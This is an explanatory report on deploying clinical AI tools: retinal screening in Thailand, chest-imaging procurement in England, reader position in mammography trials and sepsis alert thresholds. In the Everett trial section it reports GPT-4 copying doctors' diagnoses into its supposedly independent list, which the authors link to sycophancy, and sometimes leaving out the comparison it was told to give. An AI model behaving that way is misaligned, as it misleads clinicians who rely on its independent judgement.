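In use, the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary and spent time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet.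 One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

It is reasonable for a model to reject a blurred photograph, but the study's rules caused trouble by requiring a referral for every rejected image. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed this rule during the study, so that eye specialists first reviewed the ungradable images together with the patient's records. This spared some patients a journey without any change to the model.

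When the tool worked, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a paper on AI in low-resource settings, attributes the tool's failures to a lack of understanding of the clinics' existing workflows. That criticism is a little harsh, since the researchers were there to find such problems under supervision, before any wider launch. Google's study is limited as evidence because the company was assessing its own product, there were no comparison clinics, and observations and interviews can't show whether patients kept more of their sight.

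It also leaves open what happens after a referral. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study in Thailand's national programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and 2,412 of the 7,651 patients (31.5%) were referred for disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. If Thailand met its target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year, or 13,500 per retinal specialist. A tool could do much of that reading, although specialists in this study still checked every image for safety. At the same referral rate, about 850,000 people a year would need an examination, or 4,250 per specialist if nobody else could examine them. The study's patients may not be typical, and other eye doctors could share the work, but a health ministry should do this calculation before expanding screening.

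Other companies sell similar tools. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a prospective evaluation of one, EyeArt, in 30,000 consecutive patients at three UK centres. The Thai rejection rate comes from one system in 11 clinics, and other products may reject fewer images. But a clinic buying any of them still has to decide what to do with a photograph the software can't read.

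### Chest-imaging AI in English hospitals

In the Thai clinics, the main problems appeared once nurses began using the tool, but in England much of the difficulty came earlier. In July 2023 the government launched a £21 million fund to put AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 of England's 124 acute NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, and each network was to choose a tool for all its participating trusts.

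Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed 10 of the networks between March and September 2024. They interviewed 51 network staff, hospital staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents. They studied three networks in more depth, looking at two trusts in each.

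| Milestone | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts agreed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
| First clinical use | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using a tool | 66 in the programme | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The plan allowed about a month between contract and first use. In the three networks studied in depth, trusts went live two to nine months after the contract.

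Choosing a supplier was slow. Each network received between four and nine bids, and the panels that scored them needed radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and procurement specialists, all of whom had other jobs. Several panel members said they had received too much material, some of it too technical. Some doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. The bids were also hardly tailored to local IT systems. A demonstration on the hospital's own imaging system might have helped, and any buyer can ask for one.

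The networks chose two of the 16 suppliers that bid. Losing suppliers then sent every network queries, ranging from requests for feedback to legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust to manage the contract, while in others each trust did its own contracting, which added several weeks.

Next, staff had to connect the tool to the software that stores images and manages the radiologists' lists. Because trusts had different systems, many networks had to repeat this work at each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme as an opportunity to move its trusts to a shared image store, which delayed this tool but may make later ones easier to install.

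Each trust also ran its own data-protection and patient-safety approvals, and many would not or could not process another trust's forms. Some committees met rarely. One trust got a faster decision by having its clinical safety officer go through the hazards at a project meeting. Interviewees told Ramsay and colleagues that dedicated project managers made a marked difference, and six networks mentioned the value of a clinician who knew both AI and the local procedures.

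Eight networks planned to train "super users", who would then train their colleagues. Senior clinicians in some networks asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, but the training did not address that question. Staff were also short of time, particularly in winter. Pressure on services was one reason the purchase took so long, although it had also led the government to try to buy AI quickly.

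Parts of the programme did follow the procedure above. One network introduced a standard X-ray reporting code for a high suspicion of cancer, which called for a follow-up CT scan within 72 hours. The code specifies an action and a deadline, but a trust still needs enough scanner time to meet it.

Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues could not study everyday use, effects on patients or costs, so their evaluation doesn't show whether the work was worthwhile. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* describes a second phase that covers these topics. Ramsay and colleagues probably understate the difficulties. Of the two networks that did not take part in the evaluation, one was struggling badly with implementation, and the interviewees were closely involved in the project and may have viewed it more favourably than their colleagues.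 A single hospital buying one tool with its own money would avoid some of the contracting trouble, but it would still need the IT connections, approvals and training.

### The work that falls on nurses and technicians

A plan that lists only the tool's output and the doctor's response misses much of the work. In Thailand, nurses retook photographs and dealt with patients who were tired of waiting. Suppose a nurse screens 40 patients in a morning at six minutes each and has to retake photographs for eight of them. If each retake takes four minutes, she loses 32 minutes, enough time to screen five more patients. A buyer can get the real figures by trying the tool on its own equipment for a few days and counting the retakes.

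In English trusts without a dedicated project manager, healthcare staff often arranged meetings and chased approvals on top of their daily work. Seven networks had trouble supplying the data the programme required to measure its benefits, because many trusts' systems couldn't link the records automatically and staff had to do it instead. Trusts did not control access to the diagnostic system person by person, so one site decided to keep a formal log of which diagnostics staff had been trained. Its staff recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the users change more often.

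Alerts create another kind of work. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how Duke University's hospital sent its sepsis alerts to rapid response nurses, who then had to inform the doctors. The nurses' calls are part of the workflow, so the plan needs to allow time for them.

Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) object in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* that the US National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI never explicitly mentions nurses, although they are the largest part of the healthcare workforce. They want nurses to help define the problem, map the workflow and assess vendors from the start of a project, partly because nurses enter much of the data in patients' charts and know which entries are reliable. They concede that few studies have compared projects with and without nurses' involvement, so nobody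 knows how much it improves results. Still, asking nurses takes little effort, and the Thai nurses knew things about lighting, queues and patients' journeys that the model's developers needed to know.

### Why pilots often fail to become routine care

A pilot usually has temporary funding, a few enthusiasts and extra attention from the vendor. Once these are gone, somebody has to pay for the tool, maintain its connections and approve its updates. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pilot trap" for the failure of technically promising tools to get past this point.

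Tian and colleagues accept the usual explanation, that hospitals lack clear ownership and rules for AI, but consider it incomplete. They think hospitals can't fully design such rules in advance, because hospitals learn what they need to settle only by using AI in practice, and many pilots end before that happens. A hospital should therefore start with a minimal structure and add to it as problems arise.

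Their evidence is a case study of one large hospital in Hebei, China, where several of the authors work. They traced 18 months of its AI programme through 17 sets of documents, including meeting materials, work reports and regulatory filings. Three uses of AI stayed in operation: a chatbot that asked outpatients about their symptoms before appointments, treatment suggestions for cancer team meetings, and predictions of patients' blood levels of the antidepressant duloxetine.

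Two episodes support the argument. Laboratory records arrived in inconsistent formats, so staff had to reconcile the duloxetine data by hand until the departments agreed on a standard. The hospital also suspended the cancer tool because clinicians were unsure what role its suggestions should play, and resumed using it after defining the suggestions as advice subject to the clinicians' authority. Watching a few cancer meetings beforehand might have revealed the second problem, but problems like the first often stay hidden until somebody connects the systems.

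The measured findings are much narrower than the theory. The chatbot ran for over 12 months, completed more than 24,000 conversations across five departments and reached about 110 a day. These counts show that the hospital kept using it, but not how many patients declined, whether doctors read the summaries or whether anyone's care improved. Tian and colleagues state that the counts are not evidence of clinical effectiveness. They also didn't study a pilot that ended, so they can't show that pilots fail because they end too early.

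Cary and colleagues advise nearly the opposite: setting up a governance committee with defined powers before selecting or piloting any tool. The Hebei case partly supports this. The hospital created a laboratory with formal responsibility for AI before introducing the tools widely, and it obtained regulatory authorization for the cancer tool before broader clinical use. Both positions allow a hospital to name an owner at the start and leave detailed procedures, such as how to reconcile laboratory formats, until staff have seen the problem.

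The English programme suggests that a successful pilot may also fail to spread because the technical work and approvals have been completed for only one hospital. Trusts in the programme had national funding and shared a chosen tool within each network, yet many had to repeat both.

A pilot should end if the tool saved no time or its warnings led to no useful action. Hospitals can make this easier to judge by deciding beforehand what result would justify keeping the tool, who would then pay for it, and which member of staff would take over the work the vendor's team did during the pilot.

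## Choosing when the clinician sees the output

Once a hospital knows which decision it wants to change, it has to choose when the tool's output reaches the person who makes that decision. The same model can mark a scan before the radiologist opens it, while she reads it, or after she has recorded her opinion. The hospital can also hide the output from her and use it only to change the order in which she reads scans.

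Papers give these positions different names. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (2024), a systematic review, sorts tools into first readers, second readers (concurrent or sequential), gatekeepers and triage tools. A buyer should ask the vendor what appears on the screen, and when, rather than rely on these names.

Few studies have compared these positions, so the second column of this table is based partly on the reliance experiments described earlier and partly on reasoning.

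| Position | Likely reliance error | Cost in time | When the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinician's own judgement | Over-reliance | Little, and it may save time | The clinician starts from a wrong answer and has none of her own to compare with it |
| Alongside it | Over-reliance, mainly on what the tool leaves unmarked | A few seconds to check each mark | A missed finding looks like healthy tissue |
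| After it | Under-reliance, if the clinician defends her first answer | A full unaided reading, then a review | The clinician has her own answer to fall back on |
| Reordering the worklist | Less care with images at the bottom | None for the reader, but other patients wait longer | A missed urgent case may wait longer than it would have without the tool |
| Independent second reader | Under-reliance, if colleagues overrule the tool | Saves one human reading, but may add meetings | The human reader may catch a miss, and a meeting can dismiss a false alarm |
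| Safety net after a normal reading | Under-reliance, if most alerts are false | A short review of a few cases | A miss produces no alert, and the ordinary reading stands |
| In place of a reader for low-risk cases | Over-reliance, built into the workflow | The largest saving | A patient with a missed disease gets one human reader, or none |

### Before, alongside or after the clinician's judgement

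Showing the output first may cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Psychologists described anchoring in 1974. By 1983, developers of medical software were trying having the doctor go first, with programs that criticised the doctor's plan instead of proposing one. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) draws on this history and on more recent experiments. One of these, *Who goes first?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), found anchoring when radiologists saw the AI's findings before making their own assessment.

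Showing the output first probably makes clinicians follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong, which raises over-reliance and lowers under-reliance. As in the earlier worked example, this anchoring helps if the tool is more accurate than the clinicians and hurts if it is less accurate. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its clinicians are compared with the tool before it decides when to show them the output.

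When the output appears alongside the image, the main danger is that the radiologist will miss a tumour the tool didn't mark. A false mark gives the radiologist a place to look, but an unmarked tumour looks the same as tissue the tool was right not to mark. This may be why missed cancers misled the readers in Chen's mammography study and false marks did not. Showing the output this way can add little reading time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading took about two and a half minutes with or without it.

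Asking for the clinician's answer before showing the output protects her independent opinion and keeps her in practice, but it requires her to read every case unaided. A hurried doctor can also type in a placeholder to get to the output, in which case the extra step adds work without either benefit. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order, so their results may not hold for tools that show their output immediately.

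A second look from an AI tool should help most where clinicians miss the most findings. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviews tools that help doctors find fractures on X-rays. The tools helped trainees, emergency doctors and other less experienced readers most. They worked well for hips and limbs, but on rib X-rays extra false alarms sometimes offset the benefit, and on neck X-rays the tools were less sensitive than senior radiologists. A hospital could reasonably use such a tool for hip X-rays but not for neck X-rays.

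### A trial of AI first against AI second

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomized trial between December 2024 and January 2025. Seventy US doctors, almost all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and criticise both.

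The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could read the model's analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case and their answers, and finally kept or revised those answers. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

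The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. A gap of 3 points could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller effect of order. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Its doctors also took less time per case, 631 seconds against 688. The time difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six AI-second doctors who had not followed the instructions.

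Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. That baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's 7-point improvement may come from looking at the case again. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem because it comes from different doctors. Neither group beat the model alone, which scored 87% to 90% depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

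A doctor who copied the model would therefore have done well, which may be why seeing its output first looked so good. Copying a newer, more accurate model would work even better on cases like these. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how AI-first doctors do when the model is wrong. The Qazi trial suggests they might do badly.

AI-second records what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's output, which AI-first can't do. Everett and colleagues could therefore compare doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps before and after they saw the AI's analysis. Scores rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that uses this order collects the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer as part of ordinary work, and only has to add a reference answer to measure reliance.

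The model showed the clearest evidence of anchoring. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. In 14 of 29 AI-second cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. When the researchers compared doctors' answers with lists the model had produced without seeing them, all three matched in only 1 of 29. For next steps, the figures were 15 and 7. This was an unplanned analysis of two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

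Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. They suspect that the AI-first doctors anchored on the model too, but they did not measure this effect.

Software can keep the model from anchoring on the doctor's answer by running the model on the case alone, storing the result and showing it after the doctor has answered. An image-analysis tool that never receives the radiologist's opinion can't be influenced by it. However, storing the result wouldn't stop the model from leaving out the comparison it was supposed to display, which happened in 10% of AI-second cases.

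### Reordering the worklist

A tool that reorders the worklist can help without changing the radiologist's opinion, because she reads suspicious images sooner. But every image that moves up delays the ones it passes. Suppose 60 X-rays are waiting and each takes two minutes to read. An X-ray showing a collapsed lung would wait 98 minutes in fiftieth place, but would be read immediately if the tool moved it to the top. If the tool misses a collapsed lung on the X-ray in tenth place and moves 15 images from behind it to the front, that patient's wait grows from 18 minutes to 48. The wait grows further if newly flagged images keep arriving.

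Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated an AI-prioritized worklist at a university hospital and warned that images the tool misses can move to the end of the list and wait dangerously long. A hospital can limit this danger by setting a maximum wait, after which any unread image goes to the top. According to *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, the average time to a report on critical findings in the simulation fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50.

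The time a tool saves depends partly on whether it moves the scan up the reading list or only displays a notice. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which active reordering cut reporting times by 43.7% and passive notices cut them by 7.6%. The time saved also depends on the existing wait. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes one tool that cut the wait for reports on lung clots found by chance on cancer patients' scans from several days to 91 minutes. Another tool cut the average wait for brain bleeds in emergency patients only from 75 minutes to 69, presumably because staff were already reading those scans quickly.

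Faster reports don't necessarily lead to faster care. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether they do in LungIMPACT, a randomized trial at five English NHS trusts. They analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that general practices and other primary care services had requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomized days rather than patients. On some days, the AI tool sent an alert to the worklist for each suspicious X-ray so that staff could report it immediately. On the other days, it sent no alerts. Staff could see the tool's marks when they reported an image on either kind of day.

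| Median time from X-ray | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Under England's recommended pathway, patients with a suspicious X-ray should ideally have a CT scan the same day, but the trial recorded 88 same-day scans with alerts on and 84 with alerts off. Woznitza and colleagues think the trusts lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. They conclude that hospitals shouldn't include worklist reordering when they install chest X-ray AI for this purpose.

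They contrast this result with an earlier trial, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues' *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022). Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and could send patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial included only 49 cancers, compared with 558 in LungIMPACT, but it suggests that an alert has to trigger the next test as well as the next reading. Stroke care shows a similar effect where a team is ready to act. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study in which AI detection of blocked brain arteries was associated with starting the procedure 23 minutes sooner.

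Because the marks were visible on all days, LungIMPACT says little about whether AI helps radiologists read X-rays. It does show how much checking the marks can create. The tool and the report disagreed on at least one finding in 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher share of actionable cases, apparently because it includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed.)

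Some dismissed flags may have mattered. In 53 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, the report was normal but the tool had flagged something. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose report and tool reading were both abnormal. The delay could reflect under-reliance on the tool, but the tool may have flagged something other than the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite reporting errors.

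### Replacing a reader in Swedish breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer. A programme can therefore use an AI tool to assist the radiologists as they read, to check the mammograms after they have finished, or to replace one of the two radiologists.

The MASAI trial in Sweden combined the first and last of these. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the tool marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports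 that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, 1,000 women would need about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, close to the 44% reduction in workload that the trial reported.

The first analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers presented this as evidence that detection had not declined. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found rates of 6.4 and 5.0, which is 29% higher with AI.

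The new workflow could find more cancers at screening and still be unsafe if it caught many small, slow-growing cancers but missed dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| Final MASAI results | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
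| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the interval's upper limit, 18% higher, is just within that margin. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without it and calls this 12% fewer without mentioning the uncertainty.

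The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and most of it came from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the published rates, screening with AI found cancer in about 75 more women, while only 11 fewer had an interval cancer. So most of the extra cancers probably would have come to light after more than two years or would never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms leads to unnecessary treatment. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but two years of follow-up can't settle the question.

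Under MASAI's rule, a mammogram has only one reader if the tool gives it less than the top score. *Performance across different versions* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had detected, so the other 12.9% would have had one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a software update can change who gets a second reader even if the programme keeps the same rule.

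Another design uses the tool as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the tool's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The output can't bias the initial readings, but the radiologists at the meeting may still dismiss a correct flag. One radiologist plus the tool found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests.

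### The safety net in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious arrangement, known as PRAIM, studied between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but each could choose case by case whether to use a viewer with two AI functions. The first tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of them all, as normal in the worklist. The second was a safety net that showed nothing while the radiologist read. If she judged a highly suspicious examination normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

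Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group, or one for every 117 women. They changed their reading in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Safety-net examinations took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the tool classified as neither normal nor highly suspicious. Because alerts were rare, the extra time averages roughly a second per woman.

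If the tool doesn't recognise a cancer, no alert appears and the woman has the same two readers as before. The safety net doesn't help when a radiologist rejects a correct alert. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the women in these cases had cancer.

The normal tag encourages radiologists to read faster. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that carried it. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias. It may also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Among examinations the tool classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. Over-reliance on the tag would produce such a difference, but the counts are small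 and the groups had a different mix of radiologists, so this may not be a real effect.

### What the randomized and observational studies can support

Randomization made MASAI's two groups of women alike except for chance differences, so the reading method is the most likely cause of any large gap between their results. But because the trial tested the whole workflow, it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending fewer examinations to a second reader.

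In PRAIM, an observational study, the radiologists decided which examinations went into the AI group, and their choice often depended on the tool's output. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first had no synchronized zoom for comparing all four images. The switching left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis to adjust for this.

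| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may well be correct, because Eisemann and colleagues chose the method after testing several on simulated data, and it showed almost no effect when they applied it to a sham intervention. But the result depends on the adjustment accounting for everything that influenced the radiologists' choices, which nobody can fully verify. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the tool.

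PRAIM has strengths that MASAI lacks. It covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, so its results are less likely to reflect one unusual clinic. It also showed that radiologists will work around a tool that lacks a feature they need, which a trial with a stricter protocol might have missed. A programme similar to Sweden's could cite MASAI as grounds for dropping the second reader on low-scoring examinations. PRAIM is better evidence of what happens when ordinary clinics can use a tool as they like, though it has not yet reported interval cancers.

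Neither study justifies leaving examinations with no human reader. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The reading workload fell by 56.7%, recalls were 15% lower than without AI, and cancer detection was still 16.7% higher. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they do now. Those examinations would contain a higher proportion of cancers, and the earlier study of reader bias suggests that this alone can change how people read. If the tag made radiologists less careful, the 20 cancers they found in tagged examinations would also understate how many would be missed if nobody read those examinations.

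### Matching the position to the task

The choice depends on how the tool and the clinicians compare on local patients, how long cases now wait, and who is free to act:

- Show the output first if the tool is clearly more accurate than the clinicians who will use it and they can still catch a wrong answer before it harms a patient.
- Show it alongside the image if clinicians can check a mark in seconds and the tool rarely misses what they would have found alone.
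- Show it afterwards if clinicians are about as accurate as the tool or better, a wrong decision is hard to reverse, and they have time for a proper first answer.
- Reorder the worklist if images wait for hours or days, few of them are urgent, and staff can act as soon as they have the report.
- Use the tool as an independent reader if the service already has double reading and a meeting to settle disagreements.
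- Add a safety net if clinicians read many normal cases, the condition is rare, and false alerts are few enough that people will take each one seriously.
- Replace a reader only if a randomized trial in a similar population has followed up the patients whom the new workflow cleared, and the service can do the same after launch.

A hospital that doesn't yet know how its clinicians compare with the tool can start by showing them the output after they have made their own judgment, and use the record to calculate both error rates. If the clinicians lose more correct answers by ignoring the tool than by following it, the hospital has a reason to try showing the output earlier.

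## Sending risk alerts to someone who can act

A radiologist already has the scan open when a tool marks it. But when a sepsis score rises on a ward, the nurse may be with another patient and the doctor in another building, so the hospital has to get the warning to one of them. It has to decide what score triggers an alert, who receives it, what form it takes, what response is required, and who is alerted next if nobody responds.

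The choices are the same for tools that predict other kinds of deterioration, such as a ward patient's need for intensive care, but most of the evidence here is about sepsis.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model in 1,000 admissions

Epic Systems, a US maker of EHR software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions to their own health system. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). The table gives their counts per 1,000 admissions.

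| Per 1,000 admissions | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had sepsis | 66 |
| Had sepsis and the model flagged them | 22 |
| Had sepsis and the model missed them | 44 |
| Had no sepsis but the model flagged them | 159 |
| Flagged for each case found | 8.3 |

Of the 22 patients found, about 17 got antibiotics in time anyway, so an alert might have sped up treatment for only about five. Staff would have had to check 181 flagged patients to help those five, or about 38 for each.

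These figures count each patient once, but a score that changes every 15 minutes can trigger many alerts for the same person. Patient Safety Solutions reports that if clinicians reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would do 109 assessments for each case. (Its figure for one alert per patient is 15, which is higher than the study's counts imply, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

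Part of the dispute with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The definition can greatly change the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them.

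In some settings, the first version would have performed poorly even with a different definition. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments. It flagged 14.7% of the patients who developed sepsis within six hours, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. With the old model, the range was 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. The new model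 therefore requires roughly half as many checks to find each case, though most of its alerts are still false.

The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so no threshold would have helped them.

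The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The study could then count a false alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small.

Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis alert, and that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second. A hospital with an Epic sepsis alert should check which version it has.

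### What a lower threshold costs

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the US Northeast, without showing clinicians the scores. Their results can be used to compare two thresholds. Most visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, so sepsis was less common than in the Michigan table.

| Per 1,000 hospital visits | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
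|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases found, out of 29 | 18 | 24 |
| False alerts | 70 | 188 |
| Patients flagged in total | 88 | 212 |
| Patients flagged for each case found | 5 | 8.7 |

The last row understates the extra work at the lower threshold. Using that threshold finds six or seven more cases but flags 124 more patients, so each extra case takes about 19 more checks. If a check takes a nurse ten minutes, the work per 1,000 visits rises from about 15 hours to 35.

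Each time the alert threshold is lowered further, the number of false alarms added for each extra true one usually rises, because the remaining cases look more like healthy patients. *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* reports three thresholds for another model. Raising its sensitivity from 20% to 42% added between five and six false alarms for each extra true one, and raising it from 42% to 85% added nearly 16.

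A hospital might still choose the lower threshold, since a missed case can be fatal and a check does little harm. That argument is weaker if staff respond to alerts by starting antibiotics instead of examining the patient. The lower threshold is also practical only if someone has the extra 20 hours it requires.

Buyers should ask whether a vendor's false-alert figures count patients or alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the second Epic model at three hospitals near Boston. There were 6 false alerts for each true one when the researchers counted each patient once, and 24 when they judged the score repeatedly during the stay. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. Staff would evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each true one over a whole hospital stay, and 21 to 35 if they were looking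 for sepsis in the next 12 hours.

The first kind of figure is relevant to a watch list, where a nurse adds a patient once and then monitors them. The second is a better guide to the load from alerts that interrupt staff. A hospital could therefore put patients with moderate scores on a watch list and interrupt staff only for high scores.

### Alert fatigue

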